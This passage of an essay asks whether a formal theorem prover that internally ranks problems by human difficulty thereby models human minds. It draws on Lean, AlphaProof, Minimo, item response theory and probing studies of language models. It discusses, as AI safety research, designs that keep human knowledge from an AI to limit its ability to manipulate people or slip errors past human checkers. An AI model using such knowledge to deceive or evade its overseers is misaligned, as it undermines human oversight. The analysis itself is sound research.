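# Does representing how hard humans find a problem amount to a safety-relevant model of human minds?

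## Formal provers, AI kept ignorant of people, and the question

A formal prover is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in a language a computer can check. These systems interest AI safety researchers partly because mathematics seems to have nothing to do with people. The idea is that a very capable AI trained only on mathematics might be useful but contain almost no information about human psychology, which would leave it poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate anyone.

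Whether that works depends on what a prover learns from mathematical training. Suppose developers build such a prover, and a researcher finds a signal inside it that ranks problems by human difficulty, meaning how often people of a given population and ability fail them. Anyone who read the signal could predict that most contestants will solve problem A and few will solve problem B, even though the training data described no people. Is the signal knowledge of people, or is it knowledge of the problems that would be the same whoever tried to solve them?

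### Lean and the proof kernel

Much of the work on formal provers uses Lean, an interactive theorem prover based on dependent type theory (*The Lean Language Reference*). In such a theory, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type, which Lean users call a proof term. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) gives a small example: if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. The proof term is a function that takes a pair (evidence for P, evidence for Q) and returns the pair in the opposite order. The proof is valid if this function has the right type.

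Large proof terms are tedious to write by hand, so people and AI systems mostly write tactics instead. A tactic is a small program that changes the current list of hypotheses and goals and builds a piece of the proof term as it does so. The finished term then goes to the proof kernel, a small trusted program that only checks whether a formal proof is valid. The result is sound even if a tactic has bugs or an unreliable neural network chose it, because the kernel checks the term regardless of where it came from.

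The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches its intended informal meaning, and the same manual warns that a successful check is meaningful only if it does. The Lean community checked for this in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of code. According to the Chinese news site 科学网 (2026), in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证*, the community ran several independent checkers on the proof and built an isolated file to confirm, with two separate tools, that the theorem in the code was the standard statement of the hypothesis. So although logic alone determines whether a proof passes, people usually choose what to prove.

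### Training against a checker, and looking inside the result

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts at a task, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Lean makes the reward automatic. In the basic set-up that Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, start from, an attempted proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. A widely used algorithm then compares several attempts at the same problem, and gives attempt *i* the score

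A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group. Say two attempts out of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25, each success scores about +1.7, and each failure about −0.6. If six of the eight succeed, a success scores only about +0.6 and a failure about −1.7. If all succeed or all fail, the attempts don't differ and there is nothing to learn from. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, who trained a family of open Lean provers, go further and keep a problem in this stage only when between one and five of eight attempts succeed.

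(Kim and Yun also use finer feedback. Lean reports which tactics went through and where the first error occurred, so they give each tactic its own credit and count everything from the first error onwards as failed. None of this involves a human judge either.)

Machine difficulty, meaning how often a given AI system fails a problem or how much search it needs, is therefore part of the training process even without any reference to humans. A prover trained this way probably has some internal signal of difficulty. The question is whether that signal tracks difficulty for the machine or for humans.

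Researchers look for such a signal in a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute between input and output. These numbers come without labels, so researchers train a probe, a simple predictor that estimates some quantity from them. The simplest kind is linear: ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations for one problem and ŷ is the predicted difficulty. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on problems whose difficulty is already known, then test the predictions on other problems. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) used this method to predict how difficult humans find problems from language models' activations.

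A successful probe shows only that some weighted sum of the activations orders problems roughly as people's results do. The researcher supplies the human failure rates and uses them to choose the weights w. The network itself may not use that sum, and nothing in it need be labelled "human".

### Keeping people out of the training data

A proposed domain-restricted design would train a capable AI on a narrow domain and keep information about people out of its training. Its advocates hope that people could audit the system's output with some confidence, because training would not have fitted that output to what people find convincing. They also hope that if the system had bad goals or bugs, it would have little knowledge of human psychology to misuse.

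The idea owes a good deal to *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). There, the term "human models" covers models that a system learns from expressions of human values (stated preferences, observed behaviour, approval), models of the processes that generate those expressions, and attempts to model or imitate other aspects of human cognition or behaviour. The paper's example is an accurate machine-learning model of whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

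A ranking of mathematics problems is very different from that example. It arguably still falls under "other aspects of human cognition or behaviour", since failing at problems is something people do. But the definition is mostly about what an approach aims to model, and the difficulty signal in the imagined prover was an unintended by-product. So the definition doesn't settle this case, and it was probably never meant to settle cases like it.

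Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving as one example of a complex task that is independent of humans, though they add that it isn't obvious how solving such a task would get anyone a better future. Later in the essay, they write that even tasks that look independent "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". They apply this to puzzle solving, since puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. They don't estimate how much information leaks or what a system could do with it. The leak still matters to their position, because they think a project should choose early either to model humans very well or to avoid modelling them at all, and accidentally picking up partial information about people does neither.

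### Where human choices enter a prover's training

The leak is easiest to see in a real system such as AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind prover that Hubert and colleagues describe. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Its main training phase draws on AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Chess has one starting position, but a prover needs a supply of statements to work on.

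AlphaProof's problems originally came from people. Hubert and colleagues took about 1 million problems written in ordinary language, and a language model translated them into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative versions of the same problem. On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, the translator got only 60% right at the first attempt. The errors did little harm, because a wrong translation is still a well-formed statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. But even the mistranslated statements derive from questions that somebody thought worth asking. Contest problems in particular are heavily selected, since the people who set them want something a strong student can do in the time allowed and most students can't. A system trained on these problems therefore sees a sample of mathematics that human ability has already shaped.

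Human choices also reach a formal prover through its library. Mathlib, the community library of formal mathematics, has over a million lines according to the Lean project, and people decided which definitions and lemmas to include. A lemma in the library shortens every proof that can use it, so these decisions change which theorems are easy for a machine. AlphaProof's developers also trained it directly on about 300,000 steps from human-written Mathlib proofs before reinforcement learning began, and a tenth of the training examples during reinforcement learning still came from that set.

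AlphaProof's network proposes tactics and also outputs a value, which estimates how hard the remaining proof is. Each tactic carries a reward of −1, so a value of −12 means the network predicts twelve more tactics (along the longest branch, if the proof has split into several goals). Before any reinforcement learning, the developers fitted this output to the structure of the proofs in Mathlib, so it began as an estimate of how many more steps a human-written proof would take. Reinforcement learning then shifted it towards the proofs that the system found itself. It is unclear how much of the human influence remains after about a million training steps.

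Before all of this, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of public code and mathematical text, repeated roughly 50 times. People wrote that text for other people. Mathematical prose is full of remarks about what is obvious and what is difficult, and of longer explanations for the steps that readers tend to miss. So although AlphaProof's subject matter is narrow, it doesn't test what happens when developers keep an AI ignorant of people.

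The order of a curriculum can reflect human difficulty even more directly. Leang and colleagues sort their training problems into easy, medium and hard, and train in that order. The hard tier comes from olympiads, American contest papers, a contest forum and the top two levels of a graded problem set, so human contests largely determine the line between medium and hard. The easy tier reflects machine difficulty instead, because language models wrote it by simplifying problems that the pipeline had failed to translate or prove, guided by a list of typical Lean errors. AlphaProof has no such fixed order. A program called the matchmaker favours problems with a mixed record of success and failure, and lowers the priority of those that the system always or never solves.

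Finally, people also choose the budgets. The matchmaker allows more search after each failure, up to a cap. Leang and colleagues discard any proof too long for a window of 8,192 tokens, and Kim and Yun give Lean 15 seconds to check an attempt. These choices seem to contain very little information about human minds and a good deal about the price of hardware. They can still make a prover resemble a mathematician. A penalty on every tactic favours short proofs, which mathematicians also like, so a prover might come to favour them without learning to do so from anyone.

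### A system that starts from axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system built with nearly all of this removed. Minimo starts as a network with random weights and has no text to learn from. It receives the axioms of one domain (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory), generates its own conjectures, and tries to prove them. A grammar-like constraint on its output ensures that every conjecture is well formed, even at the start, when the network's choices are essentially random.

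When Minimo's search finds a proof, the system measures its difficulty by how probable the proof was under its own current policy, the part of the network that chooses steps. A proof whose three steps had probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 has probability 1/16, and a less probable proof counts as harder. The system labels the least probable tenth of a batch "hard" and the most probable half "trivial", and the network then learns to produce hard conjectures. Failed searches can also yield new theorems. For example, a failed attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and the system keeps that theorem with its proof.

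Poesia and colleagues still picked the axioms and the three domains, allowed 1,000 search steps per conjecture, capped conjectures at 150 tokens, and set the system to seek statements that are hard but provable. These choices convey much less about people than a million contest problems do.

They then tested Minimo on theorems that people had selected: 35 from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*, and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Success rates rose over five rounds of training, although none of these theorems were training targets. Only the last version of the system proved some of them, including the transitivity of "if and only if". So a system that starts from axioms and learns by search can develop a rough order of difficulty over theorems that humans care about. They counted successes and didn't test whether students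 find the same theorems harder. If students do, that would be good evidence that at least part of human difficulty is a task statistic, a regularity in the problems themselves that any solver could learn without learning anything specific to humans.

The conjectures look much less human. In group theory, where e is the identity element, the one that needed the longest proof in the final round was that if e = (g⁻¹)² then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). The proof took nine steps, and it's hard to imagine a mathematician stating the conjecture. Minimo can't add lemmas to its library, so it mostly makes statements harder by making them longer. They don't become more natural, in the sense of being closer to what human mathematicians would choose or expect. Minimo is also a very small system, whose longest proof in any domain had 11 steps, and the conjectures of a far more capable descendant might not be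 this alien.

The strongest mathematical systems of 2026 don't come from this line of work. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models, not one trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about unit distances in the plane. About 10,000 agents working at once resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they could read a cached copy of the internet. Claude, the model behind the Riemann proof, is also a general language model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that used Lean from the start and resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, but there too a language model wrote the proofs. Models like these learn from human writing of every kind, so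 finding human difficulty represented inside one of them is little evidence of what a prover trained without that writing would contain. A prover of comparable strength trained without it is still only a proposal.

### The argument

Someone who thinks the difficulty signal defeats the purpose of a domain-restricted design could argue as follows. Kumar and Garrabrant don't make this argument, and their remark about leaks commits them to much less.

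1. The prover encodes human difficulty.
2. Human difficulty is a fact about human minds.
3. To encode and use a fact about minds is to model minds.
4. Any model of human minds is safety-relevant: it can support predicting or manipulating people, or getting errors past human checkers, to a degree that matters for the safety of a design.

Therefore the prover contains something safety-relevant, and the restriction on its training has failed.

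The argument has a gap, because premise 3 requires the prover to *use* human difficulty, while premise 1 is only that the prover encodes it. A probe can support the claim that the prover encodes difficulty without showing that it uses it. Premise 2 looks like the safest of the four, but it leaves out the fact that a failure rate depends on both the problem and the population attempting it. A quite different kind of solver might produce much the same ranking of problems as people do.

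## What human difficulty and naturalness measure

According to Premise 2, human difficulty is a fact about human minds. This is true in the sense that a failure rate comes from people failing. A ranking of stones by how many adults can lift each one is likewise about adults, but a scale would produce nearly the same ranking without any information about adults. The two rankings would differ on a few stones, perhaps because they are smooth and hard to grip, and only those stones would be evidence about human hands. With mathematics problems, it's much less clear which property corresponds to weight, or how many problems that property would rank differently from human difficulty.

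### Putting problems and people on one scale

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, often describe difficulty with item response theory. An "item" is a single test question, and the theory gives the probability that a person answers it correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. When θ equals b, the chance is exactly one half, so b is the level of ability at which people succeed half the time. (Versions for multiple-choice tests add a parameter for lucky guesses.)

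On an item with a = 1 and b = 1, a solver with θ = 0 succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Solvers with θ = 1 and θ = 2 succeed 50% and 73% of the time, respectively. The item's human difficulty for people at θ = 0 is therefore 73%, the probability that they fail.

Researchers don't observe a, b or θ directly. They estimate them from a table of who got which item right, by finding the values that make the table most probable. The table doesn't determine the zero point of the scale, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Researchers commonly set zero at the average ability of the people who took the test. If a population whose average ability is one unit higher takes the same test, the item with b = 1 becomes an item with b = 0, even though its wording hasn't changed.

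So far, changing the population shifts every item equally and leaves their order unchanged. When items differ in discrimination, the order can change too. Suppose item X has a = 0.5 and b = 0, while item Y has a = 2 and b = 0.5. Among people with θ = −1, 38% solve X and 5% solve Y. Among people with θ = 2, 73% solve X and 95% solve Y. Which item is harder therefore depends on who is attempting them.

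Many datasets use plain failure rates instead of an item response model. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, collected 339 mathematics items from South Korea's college entrance exam, with error rates from yearly cohorts of roughly half a million people. They couldn't fit an item response model because the public figures don't include individual answers. Failure rates can also be calculated for solvers that aren't people. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define a problem's difficulty as the share of eight language models that fail it, and stress that the number depends on which models are in the set.

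### Items that are harder for one group

An item can be harder for people in one group than for people of equal overall ability in another. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. One way to measure it is to estimate the item's difficulty separately for each group, use the rest of the test to place both groups on a common scale, and subtract one difficulty from the other.

Martiniello (2009), in *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners*, did this for a state mathematics test that 68,839 fourth graders took in 2003, of whom 3,179 were still learning English. Across 34 items, the difference in b between English learners and other pupils ranged from −0.50 to 1.00, where a positive number means that the item was harder for English learners. If a = 1, a difference of 1.00 means that an English learner has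 a 27% chance of success on an item where another pupil with the same mathematical ability has a 50% chance. The difference increased with the complexity of the item's non-mathematical language (correlation 0.58), but the increase was smaller for items where a diagram, table or equation helped children work out what the text meant.

Martiniello (2013) gave an example of how this happens in a conference talk. In the problem, a girl wins a game if she spins an even number on "a spinner identical to the one shown below". Most of the English learners interviewed took "one" to mean the number 1. This difficulty is unrelated to even numbers, and a solver given the problem as a formal statement in Lean would not face it, because the formal statement has no pronouns.

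Besides language, a problem's subject matter can affect how hard people find it. Muskens, Frankenhuis and Borghans (2024), in *Math items about real-world content lower test-scores of students*, analysed international tests from 58 countries. For example, their paper contrasts dividing 240 by 6 with distributing 240 euros among 6 friends, which takes the same arithmetic. They preregistered the prediction that items about money, food or social interaction would suit children from poorer homes, who have more practice with such problems, but they found the opposite. Given the same average performance, the odds of a correct answer on these items were about 18% lower in grade 4, and 16% lower in grade 8, for the poorest group than for the richest (as measured by the number of books at home). The cause might be that money worries capture attention, that a vivid story is harder to turn into a calculation,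 or that the items remind children of a stigma. Researchers who had studied the lives of such children still got the direction wrong, so predicting this part of human difficulty seems to take a rather good understanding of people.

But for most items, group differences are modest. The standard deviation of Martiniello's measure was 0.26, and a difference of that size would lower a 50% success rate by about 7 percentage points if a = 1. Success rates on the same items ranged from 43% to 93%. Liu and Bradley (2021), in *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment*, analyzed American 15-year-olds' results on 76 items from an international exam. Their three detection methods agreed on a group difference in only 10 items, all of them harder for students who spoke another language at home. Only 670 students were in that group, so the methods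 may well have missed small differences.

This method can't detect a disadvantage that is the same on every item, or a source of difficulty that both groups share. If poor English made every item harder by the same amount, the fitted model would give English learners a lower θ and show no differential functioning. An item that is hard because human memory is short is hard for both groups, so the effect cancels out when they are compared.

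### What makes a problem hard

Some sources of difficulty should affect anything that solves problems by search. A solver with 10 plausible moves at each step has a million sequences to consider for a 6-step proof and 100 million for an 8-step proof. A problem that combines ideas from several areas also tends to have more plausible moves at each step. Proof length, the number of plausible moves and the number of ideas to combine are all properties of the problem, at least once it's clear which moves are available.

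There is some evidence that people and machines share these sources. When Park and colleagues let language models reason at length on the Korean items, the models' output grew by about 102 tokens for each extra percentage point of human error (a correlation of 0.59). On two sets of American contest problems, Bao and colleagues found that the length of one model's solution correlated with the failure rate of the other models at 0.49 and 0.57. Longer solutions are therefore associated with failure by both people and machines. But some of this agreement may come from the human-written training text.

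Other sources depend on facts about people:

- Working memory holds only a few things at once, so long calculations produce slips.
- Schools teach some topics and leave out others.
- Unfamiliar notation can hide a familiar problem.
- A trick that every contest student has practised makes some hard-looking problems routine.
- Misconceptions produce confident wrong answers. Some pupils judge 0.35 to be larger than 0.4 because 35 is larger than 4, although the comparison requires almost no search.

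Familiar tricks blur the boundary between the two sorts of source. Suppose a solver knows a trick that does three of the six steps at once. It now has 11 moves to choose from instead of 10 but needs only four steps, which makes about 15,000 possible sequences instead of a million. The arithmetic is the same for a student and a formal prover, but the student's tricks depend on their school and the prover's on a library such as Mathlib. So even proof length depends on the tools available.

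Euler's four-square identity is hard for people to check but easy for machines. It states that the product of two sums of four squares is also a sum of four squares, and gives the four new squares explicitly. To check it by hand, a student has to expand four squares into ten terms each, then cancel 24 of the terms in pairs. Most students would probably lose a minus sign under time pressure. Lean's `ring` tactic, which proves algebraic identities, can do it in one line.

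In the other direction, anyone can see that 11 pigeons don't fit into 10 holes with one pigeon per hole. Some automatic provers represent this problem with true-or-false variables such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 7", and use a single rule called resolution, which infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". In 1985, Armin Haken proved that with one more pigeon than holes, the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution has no short way to count. A prover with a lemma about counting finite sets can do the problem in a few steps, so "hard for machines" means little without specifying the machine and its tools.

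Language models also fail in ways that humans don't. Bao and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-8B a contest problem about a complex number, and it answered correctly. Of seven versions with the same meaning, it got two right and three wrong, and gave no usable answer to the other two. One of the versions it got wrong only moved the answer choices into a table, which would hardly trouble a student. Humans and language models are both sensitive to how a problem is presented, but different features can cause errors, such as a pronoun for a child and a table for this model.

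### Which mathematics seems natural

A prover might also encode how natural a statement, definition or proof step is. Naturalness is harder to measure than difficulty because there are no failed attempts to count.

One option is to train a model on human-written proofs and calculate how probable it finds each step. For a proof with n steps, the score would be

N = (1/n) × Σ log p(step | earlier steps),

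and a score closer to zero would mean a more expected proof. Minimo, which starts from axioms, scores difficulty in much the same way under its own policy. Replacing that policy with one fitted to human proofs turns a measure of machine difficulty into a measure of naturalness. The weakness of this score is that it rewards habit. An ingenious step is improbable by this measure, even if every mathematician who sees it prefers it to the usual one.

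Asking mathematicians to choose between pairs of proofs gets at preference more directly. A standard model for such choices is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(n_A − n_B))),

where n_A and n_B are the naturalness scores of the two proofs. This is the item response formula with a = 1, except that a second proof has taken the place of the person. It would also allow a counterpart of differential item functioning. Constructive mathematicians, who reject proofs that something exists unless the proof shows how to find it, would presumably give some classical proofs much lower scores than their colleagues do.

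Researchers could count how often later proofs use each lemma. A lemma is worth stating largely because it shortens proofs. Suppose a lemma takes 12 steps to prove and is useful in five places. Repeating the proof in each place takes 60 steps, while proving it once and citing it five times takes 17. If it's useful in only one place, stating it separately adds a step. Any system that keeps a library and is penalized for each step would benefit from keeping the lemma for the same reason, even if it was never exposed to human mathematics.

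The same goes for many definitions. Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime because, if they did, 6 could be factored as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 or 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a unique prime factorisation would need an exception. A machine that proved many theorems about factorisation would probably arrive at the same definition. Whether 0 is a natural number looks more like convention, since it is one in Lean but not in many textbooks.

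But economy of proof is relative to a body of theorems, much as b is relative to a population. The lemma was useful in five places in a library that people chose to write, and a system built to prove other theorems would get a different count. Minimo, which produced the strange conjectures, has no growing library, so it gains nothing from a statement that would be useful later. A system that could reuse its results might come to prefer statements that look more human, simply because they save work.

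Economy doesn't fully explain which proofs mathematicians find natural. The one-line proof of the four-square identity is about as short as a proof can be, but few mathematicians would call it natural. They would rather have the explanation through quaternions, a four-dimensional number system in which the size of a product equals the product of the sizes. Written out in coordinates, that fact is the identity. This preference is probably partly about economy over a larger body of mathematics, since quaternions also save work elsewhere. But in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein found that mathematicians' judgements of a proof's beauty and simplicity were almost entirely unrelated. Beauty and simplicity aren't quite the same as naturalness and economy, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it makes it hard to believe that mathematicians' preferences among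 proofs are all about saving steps. Economy probably explains more of people's choice of definitions and lemmas than of their preferences among proofs of the same theorem.

### How much of difficulty is about people

As a rough simplification, the difficulty of item i for a human group G can be split into three parts:

b_i(G) = s_i + h_i + g_i(G).

The term s_i is the part of an item's difficulty that any solver with comparable tools would share, h_i is the part common to humans in general, and g_i(G) is the part specific to the group. For a machine, the difficulty would be s_i + m_i, where m_i covers that machine's own peculiarities. Subtracting one human group's difficulty from another's cancels s_i and h_i and leaves only the g terms, which is why differential item functioning can't reveal h_i. Comparing humans with a machine cancels s_i but leaves h_i and g_i(G) mixed with m_i. Lugoloobi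 and Russell tried to predict difficulty labels for American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems. Those labels come from item response theory fitted to human attempts, so they contain s, h and g together.

How well do people and machines agree in practice? Bao and colleagues compared the failure rates of their eight models with human-derived difficulty labels, and found correlations of 0.54 on AMC problems and 0.35 on HARP, another set of American contest problems. On the Korean exam, Park and colleagues found that human error rates explained 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy from item to item when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned at length. (That corresponds to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.4. The points that examiners attach to each item did worse, at 15% and 5%.)

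These correlations are moderate, and some individual results depart from them. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B solved only about half of the Korean items, but these included 9 of the 23 that at least 93% of examinees had failed. On 11 of the 204 easier items, a larger model from the same family was usually right when it answered immediately and usually wrong when it reasoned at length.

The agreement nearly disappears in *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026), which studied 360 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates. Experts' difficulty ratings correlated at 0.80 with human contestants' scores, but at less than 0.10 with the length of the models' solutions or with the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. The models' accuracy was about the same at all three levels of difficulty. This is weaker evidence than it looks,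 because the six models were small or old (GPT-4o mini was one of them), and a model for which nearly every problem is too hard can't show much of an ordering by difficulty.

Very strong systems have the opposite problem, because they rarely fail. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% of the Korean items right, which leaves about two failures to compare. Failure rates are nearly useless as a measure of machine difficulty for such systems, and the amount of search or reasoning they need is a better one.

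The correlations could be too low or too high. Noise lowers them, since eight models allow only nine possible failure rates and many human labels are coarse. The labels also seem to depend partly on the conventions of their source. A text classifier that Helzerman and colleagues trained to predict difficulty levels got 42–57% exactly right on problems from its training dataset and 29–37% on problems from another. Training on human writing could raise the correlations by making these models agree with people more than an independent solver would. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so we can't estimate the size of s_i from these correlations.

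However, premise 2 is true only of h_i and g_i(G), which exist because of how people think and what they have learned. It isn't true of s_i, which seems to be a substantial part of the total. A system that contained only s_i could still predict human failures fairly well, given one extra number for how able the people are. To carry information about human minds in particular, a difficulty signal would have to match people on the problems where they differ from other solvers. For example, it would have to rate the comparison of 0.35 with 0.4 as harder than its length suggests, or the spinner question as harder for a child who is still learning English.

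## What has been found inside language models, and what is untested in provers

Premise 1 of the argument is that the prover encodes how hard humans find a problem. Several groups have looked for this information inside language models and found it without much trouble. Their results might suggest that a formal prover encodes it too, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Probes on 60 language models

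Most of this work uses the same difficulty labels. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, scored the problems in six datasets, three of which matter here:

- The AMC subset has 3,975 problems from American school contests (the AMC itself, the harder AIME, and the Harvard-MIT tournament). The scores come from the percentage of students who solved each problem.
- The Codeforces subset has 7,663 programming problems. The scores come from treating every attempt as a game between the contestant and the problem, and rating both sides the way chess sites rate players.
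- The GSM8K subset has 1,319 arithmetic word problems. There were no human results to use, so the scores come from how language models did on a public leaderboard.

Lugoloobi and Russell took 500 problems from each set and used 60 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They recorded each model's activations after it had read a problem and before it began to answer. They fitted a linear probe for every layer and each position at the end of the prompt, training on 80% of the problems and testing on the rest. They scored the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The best probes reached 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K.

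These scores come from the best layer and position out of many, chosen using the same problems the scores were calculated on, so they're probably a little too high. The error can't be large for AMC, because a follow-up tested on almost 3,000 separate problems got 0.83 to 0.87.

Larger models did better, but only slightly. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the curve

1 − ρ = C × N^(−α),

where ρ is the probe's score, N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. For AMC, α was 0.045. Since 10^(−0.045) is about 0.90, a model with ten times as many parameters keeps 90% of the gap to a perfect score, which would take a probe from 0.84 to about 0.86. The exponent was 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K.

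The lowest AMC score of any model was 0.82, from a coding model with half a billion parameters. A model that small can probably solve few of these problems, yet its activations rank them nearly as well as those of a model 140 times larger. So most of the ranking can't come from working out the solutions. More likely, the model recognises what kind of problem it is reading. By contrast, a prover trained without human text could solve many problems but would have read nothing about them.

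### Whether the models use the signal

Lugoloobi and Russell also tried steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 500 problems from another dataset. Steering means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model writes its answer. Steering towards "easy" raised the model's accuracy at every level of difficulty, while steering towards "hard" mostly lowered it on medium and hard problems. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it ran out of space, while the model steered towards "easy" wrote some code and got the right answer.

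This is better evidence than a probe score, because steering along a direction fitted to students' results changed what the model did. But it changed how the model itself solved problems, making its answers shorter and with more code. The experiment didn't involve predicting or influencing any student. Lugoloobi and Russell also don't report steering by the same amount in a random direction, and many different directions might get a small model out of a loop.

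They then trained the same model with reinforcement learning on 8,890 mathematics problems and fitted new probes after every step. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 64.7% to 76.2%. The AMC probes stayed stable or improved, while the GSM8K probes lost up to half their score in some layers. Versions of the model with better AMC probes tended to be more accurate, even after they removed the general trend over training.

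This result might matter for provers, which learn from a similar kind of reward. If it holds up, training against an automatic checker doesn't erase an existing human-difficulty signal. But the result comes from one run of one small model, and successive versions in a run are so alike that the reported significance (p < 0.001) is hard to trust. The signal was also present before the reinforcement learning began, so we can't tell from this experiment whether this kind of training could create one where none existed.

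### Why the AMC and GSM8K scores don't compare

Lugoloobi and Russell take the gap between 0.88 and 0.58 as evidence that models encode difficulty for humans much better than difficulty for other language models. But AMC and GSM8K differ in their problems as well as in the source of their labels, so the problems could account for some of the gap.

The AMC subset covers an enormous range. One of its easy problems asks how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes, and has a score of 0.13. One of its hard problems asks how many distinct integers can appear in a 16 × 16 table if no row or column contains more than four, and has a score of 0.78. You don't need to understand either problem very well to guess which one students fail. GSM8K consists entirely of school arithmetic, where the differences are subtler. (In the same way, it's easier to sort people by height if half of them are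 toddlers.)

Pooling several contests also lets a probe predict difficulty by recognising the contest, because the contests differ in style and subject matter. If, for illustration, 60% of the variation in difficulty lay between contests, a probe that recognised only the contest would have a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with difficulty. The common difficulty scale also draws on ratings as well as records of failure. Different students sit the AMC 8 and the Harvard-MIT tournament, so the raw percentages aren't comparable, and Ding and colleagues used an online contest community's ratings of the competitions as a reference when they put everything on one scale.

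The GSM8K labels aren't a clean measure of machine difficulty either. Ding and colleagues searched for a subset of the leaderboard's models whose results ranked the problems as closely as possible to the way people did, rather than averaging all the models. The human rankings came from 50 students, who judged which problem in a pair was harder without solving either. The resulting labels agreed with the students' majority view on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, leaving out pairs with very similar scores. Some of that agreement is expected, because the models were chosen for agreeing with people. A low probe score on these labels is therefore weak evidence that models encode human difficulty and not machine difficulty.

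### Two labels for the same problems

The follow-up removes this confound. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used only the AMC subset and labelled each problem with its human difficulty score and the model's own success rate, estimated from many attempts. They fitted a separate probe to each label, using activations from before the model began its answer, and tested the probes on 2,975 held-out problems.

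They also tried two predictors that use no information from inside the model. One used only the number of words in the problem. The other counted how often each word appeared in the problem, gave more weight to rare words, and fitted a linear formula to the weighted counts. The rank correlations are below. "Low", "medium" and "high" are settings for how long GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, reasons before it answers.

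| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty: probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty: word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model's success: probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success: word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
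| Model's success: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Even on identical problems, it's easier to read off how students did than how the model itself will do. I expect many people would have guessed the opposite.

Part of the explanation is probably noise.

GPT-OSS attempted each problem only five times. If its true chance of solving a problem is 80%, it will still get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time, which makes the label 60% or lower. At the "high" setting it also solved 84% of the problems by majority vote, so its success rates cluster near 100% and differ too little to rank well. The human labels average over many students and spread across the whole scale. But the Qwen models made 50 attempts at each problem and their probes still reached only 0.64, so noise in the labels can't fully explain the low scores.

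The two probes seem to measure different things. The correlation between the success probe's predictions and the human labels fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. The success probe was also better than the human labels at predicting which problems the model would fail. A single network can evidently support two rankings of problems, and the one that matches students is worse at predicting the network's own failures.

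Lugoloobi and colleagues then found that GPT-OSS's reasoning grew longer as human difficulty rose, even on problems that it could reliably solve, and that this pattern was stronger at the higher settings. They describe the length as reflecting a human-aligned kind of difficulty. That fairly describes the correlation, but the model doesn't need any information about humans to produce it. A student takes longer to add forty numbers than four, and a machine that always gets both sums right still has to write more for the longer one. One would expect the length result if s_i, the part of difficulty that any solver would share, is large.

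### How much the words give away

The formula in the word-frequency row reaches 0.72 just by counting words, though it can't solve a problem and nobody would say that it understands students.

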